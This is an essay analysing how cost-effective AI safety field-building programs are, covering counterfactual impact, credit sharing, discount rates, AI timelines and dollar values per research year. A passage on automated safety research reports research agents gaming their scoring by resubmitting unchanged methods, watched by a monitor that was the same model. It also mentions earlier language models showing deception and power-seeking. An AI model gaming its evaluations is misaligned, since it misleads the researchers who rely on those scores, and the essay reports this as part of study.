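The NeurIPS Social is the hardest test for this method because it spreads a tiny effect over many people. Its 150 QARYs come from an assumed lasting shift of about 0.05 in attendees' average relevance. The event cost about $15 per attendee, and attendees may have stayed little more than five minutes.

The Social scores 29,000 QARYs per $1 million and the funded scientist scores 170, so the two would tie if the shift were about 170 times smaller, or 0.0003. The original shift is equivalent to one or two of the 300 attendees moving for good from an irrelevant topic to trojans, and the smaller shift to less than a hundredth of one attendee doing so. CAIS could hold about 110 socials, for a little under $600,000, and match the scientist's QARYs per dollar if one average attendee across all of them made that move.

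Put this way, the Social looks like a good bet, since most people would expect 110 gatherings of machine-learning researchers to change at least one person's career. But at such a small scale, it is uncertain whether the effect is positive or negative. If one person who already works on safety finds the event off-putting and leaves the area, that cancels one success. Someone who changes topic after a social may also have been about to do so anyway, and only remember the conversation there as the reason.

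Follow-up data could hardly establish the Social's effect. Suppose that 5% of researchers make a lasting change of topic in any given year. About 15 of the 300 attendees would then do so without the Social, with a standard deviation of about four, and the Social is supposed to add one or two. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% with 80% probability would require following roughly 30,000 attendees and 30,000 similar researchers who didn't attend.

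In the comments on the professional analysis, a reader asked for the calculation behind the "conversions" that the Social and the workshop were supposed to produce. A modeller replied in part, as mentioned above, that the effects differed only about twofold between programs and so mattered little to the ranking. The modeller excluded engineers in the Trojan Detection Challenge from this comparison, saying that CAIS could be more confident about them.

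The reader was not persuaded, because the chart the modeller cited changed the conversion rate for every program at once, which cannot change their order. The exception for engineers also made the reader suspicious, since the effect fell outside the twofold range in the one case where the modellers claimed to know more. This suspicion is fair, as the estimates for the other groups may be similar because the same people guessed them in the same way. The Social scores about nine times as high as the workshop, so the order could reverse if the modellers misjudged the ratio between the two effects by a factor of nine. The Social's lead over the scientist is much less likely to reverse.

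### What programs know about their alumni

Participants put more into a training program than into a social event, so the program's effects should be easier to see. In *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact's staff traced the people they had offered places on an online course. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and reports a newer claim from BlueDot and an older survey from MATS.

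| Follow-up | People covered | Response rate | Evidence on what would have happened otherwise | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 342 people with offers | Not given | Staff compared applicants' plans with their later careers | 123 in AI safety, up from 18 |
| BlueDot's newest claim, in Thomas-Walters | Graduates, number not given | Not given | None | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
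| MATS's survey from about 2024, in Thomas-Walters | Alumni | 46% | Alumni judged whether their publication would have happened without MATS | 78% answered "possibly" or "probably" not |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni | Not given | Alumni named the benefits they credit to MATS | 32 named skills, 30 a stronger résumé |
| MATS, 2026 call for applicants | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Not given | None | 80% work in AI safety or security |

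None of these figures comes with a comparison group. Thomas-Walters found no published comparison group for any of the 17 programs, and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

BlueDot's analysis has the clearest account of who would have entered the field anyway. Staff looked up each person's online presence and sent a survey in January 2024. Of the 105 people who had entered AI safety since applying, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £150,000. That is £1,400 per person if the course gets credit for all 105, or £7,500 if it gets credit for only the 20.

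The 85 should count for something, because BlueDot thinks the course got them into useful roles sooner. Under the CAIS discount of 20% a year, a career is worth a quarter more if it starts a year earlier, so a year's head start for 85 people would equal about 21 additional careers that began at the later date. A three-month head start would equal about five. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much sooner they started, although the head start could double the course's effect.

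BlueDot's staff mostly didn't know who came to the sessions in 2022, so some of the 123 may have attended very little of the course. BlueDot could also run the same online search on the 108 of 450 applicants it rejected. If 30% of them were also working in AI safety by 2024, the course would look far less important than if 5% were, even though rejected applicants were probably somewhat weaker. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with the analysis's author, wrote in 2024 that people take it because the topic already interests them, so its organizers will never know which later steps it caused.

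In an older survey, MATS asked alumni about the counterfactual directly, but the headline figure of 78% combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance of not publishing could honestly answer "possibly". The response rate adds more uncertainty, because the figure would fall to 36% of those surveyed if none of the nonrespondents would have given either answer.

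Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring whom it selects instead of what it does for them. But the answer is weaker evidence for this than she implies, because people willing to work unpaid may still have lacked a mentor without MATS.

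MATS treats its 2025 survey as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to respond. For publications, at least, this bias looks small. Among respondents whose latest cohort was one of the four from 6.0 to 7.1, 39 of 53 (74%) reported a publication since the program. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has separate tracking data for the same cohorts, in which 113 of 148 fellows (76%) had published. The tracking data probably allowed more time for papers to appear, so at the time of the survey, respondents may still have been slightly more likely than fellows overall to have published. Neither figure separates the program's effect from the effect of selecting promising fellows.

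Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. In the older survey, 10% of alumni credited MATS with bringing a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who believes Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder's testimony about his own organization is more convincing than a general survey answer because he knows how it began, but he too has to guess what he would have done without MATS.

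### Three programs and one researcher

Even if every program's counterfactual effect were known perfectly, adding the scores together could overstate the total. Suppose a researcher worth 10 QARYs took a course, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship, and would have dropped out if any one of them had been missing. Each program's counterfactual effect is 10 QARYs, so the three can truthfully claim a total of 30 for a researcher worth 10. Holton's pairing of AI Safety Camp with MATS raised the same problem.

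The CAIS modellers avoid double counting within the workshop. They count a person only once if that person both submits a paper and attends. But this doesn't solve the problem when separate programs each claim credit for the same researcher.

One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it. Imagine the programs arriving one at a time in random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. The 10 QARYs appear only when the last of the three arrives. Each program comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 3.33. In general, with *n* programs, program *i* receives

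$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *N* is the full set of programs, *S* is any group that doesn't include *i*, and *v* is what a group achieves by itself. For the bootcamp, the bracket is zero unless *S* contains both the course and the fellowship. That one case has a weight of 1/3 and a gain of 10.

People who prefer the Shapley value like that the shares always add up to the total. It also gives credit to programs that could replace each other. If either of two fellowships would have been enough for the researcher, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although closing both would lose all 10 QARYs. The Shapley value gives each fellowship 5 QARYs.

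However, a funder who uses the Shapley share to decide on a single program can make the wrong choice. Say the bootcamp costs $20,000 per such researcher, the funder will pay up to $4,000 per QARY, and the other two programs will run regardless. Closing the bootcamp saves $20,000 but loses 10 QARYs, which are worth $40,000 to this funder, so it should stay open. Its Shapley share is worth only about $13,300, which is less than its cost, so a funder relying on that share would close it.

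Suppose that each of the three programs costs $20,000 per researcher and that one funder pays for them all. Each program passes its own counterfactual test, yet together they cost $60,000 for a result worth $40,000. Shapley shares would reveal the problem, but it is simpler to compare the total cost with the value of the total result. Shapley shares are more useful when several funders each look at one program and assume that the others will continue.

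Shapley shares also depend on whom the evaluator includes. If the researcher's PhD supervisor was equally necessary, each program's share drops to 2.5. If the evaluator instead leaves out the supervisor but the fellowship splits into two separately scored stages, the fellowship's combined share rises from 3.33 to 5 without any change in what it does.

### When someone else would have taken the job

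A program can change its participants' careers and still add little research. Suppose a fellowship graduate takes a post at a safety organization and produces 10 QARYs there. Without the fellowship, the organization would have hired the runner-up, who would have produced 8. If the runner-up takes an unrelated job instead, the fellowship adds 2 QARYs. If the runner-up fills another safety post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the fellowship could add close to 10.

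Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good instead. The nearest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the organization hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. MATS has the contacts to learn more, since it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the skills they needed. Thomas-Walters suggests asking each employer, when it makes a hire, who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if this candidate hadn't applied.

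How often displacement happens depends on which people are scarce. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek reviewed the evidence and thought the field probably needs more leaders, though she found many sources outdated or unreliable. She also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026. Unless the number of junior posts grows at a similar pace, many of these graduates will compete for the same jobs.

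The benefits alumni named in MATS's 2025 survey partly fit this worry. Respondents mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. These could help someone win a post over another applicant without making them a better researcher. But the most common answer was better skills, named by 32. References may also do some good even when they only change who gets the job, since they save employers time and help them choose well. Alumni who start organizations also create posts, and MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups.

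Displacement matters much less for the programs that CAIS scored highest. A professor who changes topic after a social keeps the same job and displaces nobody. A student who wins a place on a general machine-learning PhD displaces someone, but that person probably wouldn't have worked on safety. Counting displacement would therefore widen the Social's lead over a fellowship that supplies safety organizations with junior staff.

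### Just above and below the line

One way to estimate a program's effect is to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Rejected applicants as a whole are weaker than accepted ones, but the two groups near the cut-off should be much alike. If 70% of the narrowly accepted later work in AI safety, compared with 55% of the narrowly rejected, the program probably made a difference of about 15 percentage points for people near the cut-off. In the full version of this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers use all applicants' scores to predict their outcomes and check for a jump at the cut-off. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used a near-miss design of this kind to study early-career research grants.

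Thomas-Walters proposes applying the method to past applicants. Programs already have these applicants' scores, and evaluators could check public profiles to see who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Programs would need the applicants' consent or another lawful basis to use the data. In the comments, she agreed that an evaluator should publicly define the outcomes before seeing the data, since a program could otherwise run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was favorable.

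Many US agencies have peer reviewers score applications for science grants but let staff make the final choice. Researchers who studied the Kirschstein awards, a prestigious training program at the National Institutes of Health, found that the reviewers' recommendations predicted good science and later independence better than the staff's choices did. They also concluded that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many funding schemes. One likely reason is that when staff can overrule the scores, no single score separates funded applicants from rejected ones.

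MATS has the same difficulty. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). On the main research track, MATS used a composite score to choose about 600 applicants to go forward, and mentors then ranked the people who had applied to them. The cut-off at 600 is sharp, but mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of that group, so clearing it hardly changed a person's chance of a place. It would be better to compare the roughly 120 people with offers to the 63 on the waiting list, matched by mentor where possible.

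Those two groups may be fairly similar. In earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only about 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. But that range covers only people who were admitted, and applications would probably predict ratings better across the whole applicant pool.

Another difficulty is that some rejected applicants apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some of the rejected will therefore end up in the program a year later, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. Excluding them would make the effect look too large, because the rejected group would lose some of its most determined members. Rejection may also discourage people, in which case the comparison would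 overstate how much worse off participants would be if the program had never existed.

The samples are also small. With 120 people on one side and 63 on the other, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. Three cohorts of that size would lower this to about 13 points. A full discontinuity design needs even more people, and many programs are much smaller than MATS, which is why Thomas-Walters favors pooling data across programs.

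A commenter who works with ML4Good objected that the design measures the wrong people. The commenter runs a bootcamp for 15 mainly for the sake of the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth doesn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. These points can both be true, and the program may still add more through a top applicant than through a marginal one. If a top applicant would produce 100 QARYs and the program raises her chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%, it adds 5 QARYs. If a marginal applicant would produce 5 and the program raises his chance by 20 percentage points, it adds 1. Comparing applicants near the cutoff helps a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but not whether the program should exist.

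Randomizing admission among MATS's best applicants, as some commenters suggested, would give cleaner evidence. Kidd thought the benefit would probably be small because there may be only a few years left before very capable AI arrives, mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons not to assign fellows to mentors at random, but they aren't reasons against looking up what happened to past applicants.

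No AI safety program appears to have published either kind of comparison. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't released the results. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its impact assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in the wider effective altruism community is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared conference attendees with other people over time but didn't use the admissions cut-off.

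These methods would help little in measuring the effect of the Social, which turns nobody away. An organizer could invite a random half of the researchers at a conference and follow both halves, but would need about 100 events of the same size to detect the effect that CAIS assumed. Detecting an effect so small that the Social only tied with the scientist would take millions of events.

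## How much is later research worth?

In the CAIS model, research that is many years away adds little to a program's estimated value, even if the program certainly caused a student's change of career. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, a rate the modellers based mainly on how research fields grow.

### The case for 20%

New subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and someone who joins one early can influence what later researchers work on. The modellers think mechanistic interpretability might have 20% more researchers today if it had started a year sooner. They consider a discount rate as high as 30% plausible, and add that shorter timelines (less time until very capable AI) would also raise the rate.

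Strictly, a field that grows by 20% a year implies a discount of 17%, because 1/1.2 is about 0.83. A 20% discount requires 25% growth, and a 30% discount requires 43%. *Field Building Analysis* puts the growth of technical safety staff at 21% a year, which is close enough for such a rough argument.

A more serious problem is that the interpretability example is about founding a field, while most people who enter a prize or take a course join one that already exists. Exponential growth also ends, so starting a field a year sooner doesn't make it permanently larger if it would level off at 1,000 researchers anyway. By the modellers' reasoning, a new topic should have a higher discount rate than an established one like adversarial robustness, but the model uses one rate for everything.

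### The case for waiting

Other people think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models and better concepts that don't exist yet. The modellers answer that very capable AI will probably come from deep learning, so current systems are useful small-scale cases. Language models in 2023 already showed some deception and power-seeking. The modellers also expect benchmarks to remain useful even if AI designs change. They accept that better models will make some research more relevant, but think the growth of young subfields outweighs this.

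In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord made a fuller case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who works on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done right away had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He had a wait of about 25 to 35 years in mind. A tenfold gain over 30 years comes to about 8% a year.

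But Ord thought that training, changing a movement's direction and recruiting people are worth more when done early. A student program fits this advice well, since it recruits people now who will do research later. The CAIS model discounts the program's value for that delay. Ord's argument depends on the risk being decades away, though. If the risk is only a few years away, his reasoning favors doing direct research now.

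### The ceiling on a career

At 20%, a career of average ability on a topic with a relevance of 1 has a maximum value, however long it lasts:

$$\int_0^\infty 0.8^t\,dt = \frac{1}{-\ln 0.8} \approx 4.5 \text{ QARYs}$$

The first five years supply 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two-thirds of this. Everything after the tenth year adds less than half a QARY, so a program that keeps experienced researchers from leaving the field a decade from now can hardly score at all. (The limit of five years in the exchange with Holton comes from adding up whole years, each valued at its start.)

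The table shows how the limit changes with the rate, over the model's 60-year horizon. The student in the last column starts research in eight years, about when someone entering the third year of university would finish a PhD.

| Discount rate | Research years in eight years' time that equal one today | Career that starts today, in QARYs | Career that starts in eight years, in QARYs |
|---|---|---|---|
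| 30% | 17 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| 0% | 1 | 60 | 52 |

Someone who thinks that research gains 20% in value each year would trade one research year today for only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. That view may be reasonable over eight years, but it can't hold for a whole career, so a preference for later research needs an end date. At that rate, one researcher working for 60 years would produce about 300,000 QARYs, 84% of them in the last decade before retirement.

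### How the rate changes the ranking

The adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving AI cut the student programs' scores 20- to 70-fold, compared with about 14-fold for the professional programs. Changing the discount rate moves the student programs up or down relative to the three professional programs, but it doesn't change the order of the professional programs, because they all affect research that starts immediately.

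At a 20% discount rate, Undergraduate Stipends and the Trojan Detection Challenge produce almost the same number of QARYs per $1 million. The next table gives rough estimates for other rates. The stipend estimates are based on students spending years two to eight on a PhD at half productivity, and they don't account for people who leave AI.

| Discount rate | Undergraduate Stipends | Trojan Detection Challenge | Scientist on trojans, 1 year |
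|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 820 | 180 |
| 20% | 340 | 390 | 170 |
| 30% | 95 | 240 | 160 |

The stipends score twice as high as the prize at a rate of 10%, but at 30%, which the modellers call plausible, they score below the funded scientist too. The published comparison between stipends and direct funding therefore depends on which rate the modellers chose.

Among the student programs, the Student Group ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones, because some of its members are already doing PhDs. At very low rates, Undergraduate Stipends beat every other program, including the NeurIPS Social. This probably requires a rate below zero, since the Social is about 22 times as cost-effective as the stipends before any of the last-stage adjustments. At a rate below zero, late research counts for more than early research, which favors students because they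 will still be working after most of the Social's professors have retired.

### Three reasons in one rate

A single discount rate combines at least three beliefs about time. The first is that early researchers have more influence, which favors doing research now. The second is that research goes out of date as AI changes, which favors doing it later. The third is that human research may eventually stop mattering, because AI systems do it better or a disaster has already happened.

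Suppose a funder takes off 20% a year for lost influence, adds 10% for better tools, and sees a 10% chance each year that human research stops mattering. The yearly factor is

0.8 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.79,

so the funder arrives at a rate of 21%, almost the same as CAIS's. But CAIS and this funder would react differently to news. A report that AI will soon automate research should change the funder's third number a great deal, while someone whose 20% comes entirely from field growth has no term to change.

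Under the third belief, research keeps its full value until a cut-off and has none afterward, whereas a smooth discount reduces the value of each year's research a little more than the last. The next table compares a researcher who starts today with the student who finishes a PhD in eight years, leaving out any research she does before then. The rows with a cut-off have no other discount.

| Assumption | Researcher who starts today | Student who starts in eight years |
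|---|---|---|
| 20% discount, no cut-off | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Cut-off in 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| Cut-off in 10 years | 10 | 2 |
| Cut-off in 30 years | 30 | 22 |
| Equal chance of 3 or 30 years | 16.5 | 11 |

With the smooth discount, the researcher is worth six times as much as the student. With a cut-off in three years, the student's career is worth nothing, however good her training. But if the cut-off is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 30, the researcher is worth only 1.5 times as much as the student. Almost all of the value of both careers then comes from the 30-year case, where the student's late start matters little. A funder who is very unsure about timelines may therefore have more reason to support students than one who is sure that the cut-off is ten years away.

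### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of when AI will automate research changed quickly in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought forward its dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly.

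Three months later, every forecaster in the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster who had expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

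The main reason for the change was an investigation at Anthropic, an AI developer, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public version leaves out some key findings and the analysis of bottlenecks.

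The same blogger is slightly more cautious than the forecasters. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that a good plan has to work whether it arrives then or later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more skeptical. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter research tasks than the forecasts imply, with the gap growing between June and October. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released enough detail, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies.

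An evaluator could use such a forecast in the QARY formula by converting it into a yearly chance that human research stops mattering. If that chance is constant, a median of 2 years implies 29% a year, 5 years implies 13%, and 20 years implies 3%. Combined with the original 20%, these give total discount rates of 43%, 30% and 23%. At 43%, an endless career that starts today is worth 1.8 QARYs, and the student's career is worth 0.02.

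This calculation probably gives the forecasts too much weight. A superhuman AI researcher would outperform people who work without AI, but people who work with it might still add something. The milestone also mainly concerns research that makes AI more capable, and safety research may take longer to automate. A pause would also delay the milestone. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence can't pin down when AI will transform the world, and recommends planning a portfolio of work with that in mind. For field-building, this would mean funding some programs that produce results within two years and others planned on the assumption that twenty years remain.

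### Safety research by AI agents

AI agents can already do some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking, in small open models.

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero.

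For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so human guidance at the start added little, at least on these problems.

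The method works only where a benchmark exists, and new or rare failures have none. The paper's title reflects this limit with the words "well-characterized", which the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits. Other failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so agents could test far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but the monitor was the same model as the agents.

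CAIS's topic weights don't predict which topics agents will take over first. The agents made progress on both jailbreaks and power seeking because both have benchmarks. Jailbreaks are close to adversarial robustness, and power seeking is close to power aversion, which CAIS rates a hundred times as high as adversarial robustness. If human research has a cut-off date, that date will probably differ between parts of the same topic.

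### What 2,000 human hours mean

Measuring research in human hours makes sense while the field is short of researchers' time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, still describes human researchers as the bottleneck on alignment progress. But Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. If an agent's hour counted the same as a scientist's, anyone could buy 2,000 hours for $8,000 plus the cost of GPUs, and the QARY would mostly measure spending on computing.

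An evaluator could count only human hours, but agents also change what a person gets done in an hour. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. If safety researchers gain as much, then an hour in 2027 is worth 1.25 times an hour in 2026 before any discount, and

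1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

The expected gain in productivity exactly offsets the discount. Between 2025 and 2026 the gain would have more than offset the discount, since 2/1.3 × 0.8 is about 1.2.

These are self-reports, and METR suspects that the highest ones are exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa (2026), also at METR, uses the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output there. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

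The definition of a QARY refers to present-day work, which leaves open whether the standard should rise with productivity. If it does, an average scientist supplies one QARY a year in both 2023 and 2026, and the measure leaves out any gain from AI agents. If the standard stays at its 2023 level, a scientist whose output has doubled supplies two a year. The choice doesn't change how programs rank within a year, as long as agents help all researchers equally.

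Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the results. A student who learns to tune training methods against existing benchmarks will compete with a $4 agent, while one who learns to build a benchmark for a failure that nobody has measured will give the agents something new to work on. The formula scores both students the same if they work on the same topic.

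## What is a research year worth in dollars?

Nobody seems to have published a dollar value for a QARY, and no funder appears to have announced the most it would pay for one. The results from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) can therefore show that one program produces QARYs more cheaply than another, but not that either is worth its cost.

### From $35 to $209,000

In the CAIS results, the cost per QARY runs from about $35 for the NeurIPS Social to $209,000 for the Atlas Fellowship. (Dividing $1 million by the rounded scores gives slightly different figures, such as $213,000 for Atlas.) This 6,000-fold range can persist because QARYs aren't sold in a market, where buyers would leave the more expensive sellers. Each figure is an estimated average for one program at one size, so a funder can't count on buying another thousand QARYs at $35 each. A low cost per QARY also doesn't prove that a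 program is worth funding, because if a QARY were worth only $10, even the Social would cost more than its QARYs were worth.

The next table multiplies each program's QARYs by an assumed value and subtracts the cost. A program passes if the result is positive.

| Program | Cost per QARY | Net benefit at $1,000 per QARY | Net benefit at $10,000 per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Social | $35 | $145,000 | $1.5 million |
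| Hypothetical: power aversion prize | $100 | $440,000 | $4.9 million |
| Hypothetical: cheaper workshop | $140 | $215,000 | $2.5 million |
| NeurIPS Workshop | $310 | $250,000 | $3.5 million |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $2,500 | −$39,000 | $195,000 |
| Undergraduate Stipends | $2,900 | −$33,000 | $120,000 |
| Baseline: scientist | $6,000 | −$416,000 | $340,000 |
| Student Group | $7,000 | −$300,000 | $150,000 |
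| Baseline: PhD student | $29,000 | −$241,000 | −$163,000 |
| MLSS course | $52,000 | −$324,000 | −$266,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $209,000 | −$9.0 million | −$8.6 million |

At $1,000 per QARY, only the Social, the workshop and the two hypothetical programs pass. At $10,000, four more pass, two of them with little room for error. The scientist passes only if she has at least six times average ability, and the Student Group only if it produces at least 35 of its estimated 50 QARYs.

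The workshop costs nine times as much per QARY as the Social, but if a QARY is worth $1,000, the workshop has the larger net benefit because it produces more than twice as many QARYs. This matters if a funder has the staff to run only one of them.

### When the more expensive workshop is better

The choice between the two versions of the workshop depends on what a QARY is worth. The original costs $110,000 and produces 360 QARYs, while the cheaper one costs $35,000 and produces 250. The cheaper one has by far the better ratio. But the funder is really deciding whether to add $75,000 in awards, and that money buys 110 QARYs:

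($110,000 − $35,000) ÷ (360 − 250) = about $680 per QARY.

If a QARY is worth $500, the cheaper workshop has a net benefit of $90,000 and the original $70,000. At $1,000 the order reverses, with $215,000 for the cheaper workshop and $250,000 for the original. A funder who went by the ratio would choose the cheaper one even if a QARY were worth $1 million. (CAIS rounded both QARY figures, so the extra ones could cost anywhere from $625 to $750 each.)

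The $680 is also an average. Suppose that QARYs rise smoothly with the awards, along a power curve through the two published points:

$$Q = 360 \times \left(\frac{A}{100{,}000}\right)^{0.26}$$

where *A* is the money for awards. The first dollars above $25,000 then buy QARYs at about $380 each, and the last dollars before $100,000 buy them at about $1,060. On this curve, a funder who values a QARY at $1,000 should stop at about $93,000.

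This assumes that the $75,000 has no better use. If the funder could hold the cheaper workshop at two more conferences with equal success, $70,000 would produce 500 QARYs instead of 110. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* mentions repeating programs at other conferences or on other topics, but does not explore the possibility further.

### What the next dollar buys

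In the CAIS model, a bigger budget helps by attracting more participants. People enter a prize competition because of the award they can expect, which the model calculates as the total award money divided by the number of participants. Each new entrant lowers everyone's expected award, which limits how many more people a bigger budget attracts. If the number of entrants were proportional to the expected award, doubling the money would increase the number of entrants by only 41%.

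The modellers set these scaling curves "very informally", matching them to practitioners' answers about the default budget and to intuition for other budgets. They advise healthy skepticism about the results.

The Social is cheap per QARY only at about its present size. Fixed costs take up $2,700 of its $5,200 budget, so a budget half as large would pay for no attendees. A much larger budget would add few, because only so many researchers at a conference want to spend an evening talking about AI safety. If doubling the budget brought 5% more attendees, the additional QARYs would cost about $690 each, or twenty times the average. To spend $1 million at the average cost, a funder would need about 190 such socials, far more than the number of large machine-learning conferences in a year. The modellers expect workshops and prizes to scale much better, and suggest that a funder with a large budget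 run several kinds of program at once.

### What researchers are paid

One way to value a QARY is by what employers spend on a year of research. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a small research organization's 2026 budget as $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. Under its expansion plan, three more people would add about $1 million. Staff receive less than these amounts because the budget also covers programs and overhead. A commenter on *Quant model for AI safety donations* also notes that a researcher costs more than the salary once administration and office space are included.

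An average scientist who works on adversarial robustness for a year produces about 0.84 QARYs, after CAIS adjusts for delay and productivity. If the scientist costs $317,000 a year, a QARY costs about $380,000. At the $500,000 that CAIS allows for a funded scientist, it costs about $600,000. If a QARY were worth that much, every program in the table, even Atlas, would pass.

But the same $500,000 also pays for the talented scientist working on trojans, who supplies 84 QARYs at $6,000 each. The same salary therefore implies values per QARY that differ a hundredfold, depending on the person and the topic. Employers don't set pay by CAIS's weights, and a company may pay a scientist well for work that has nothing to do with safety.

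Pay also tends to understate what scarce researchers are worth. An employer pays enough to attract and keep someone, which may be much less than it would lose if they left. Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work. Raising salaries can't quickly increase the number of people with years of experience in a small field.

One early estimate of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety research used $50,000 for a researcher-year. A commenter replied that this was probably too low by about an order of magnitude, because many salaries were higher, overhead added to them, and doubling the money buys much less than twice as much good research. The estimate's author agreed that the salary should be higher, but had left it low to allow roughly for one more researcher doing more good in a small field than in a field of 10,000. Even at $500,000, the author found that a year of healthy life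 would cost about $10, which hardly changed the conclusion.

### What organizations would pay to keep someone

80,000 Hours tried to measure the worth of staff directly by asking leaders of effective altruism organizations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The table combines results from its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

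| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
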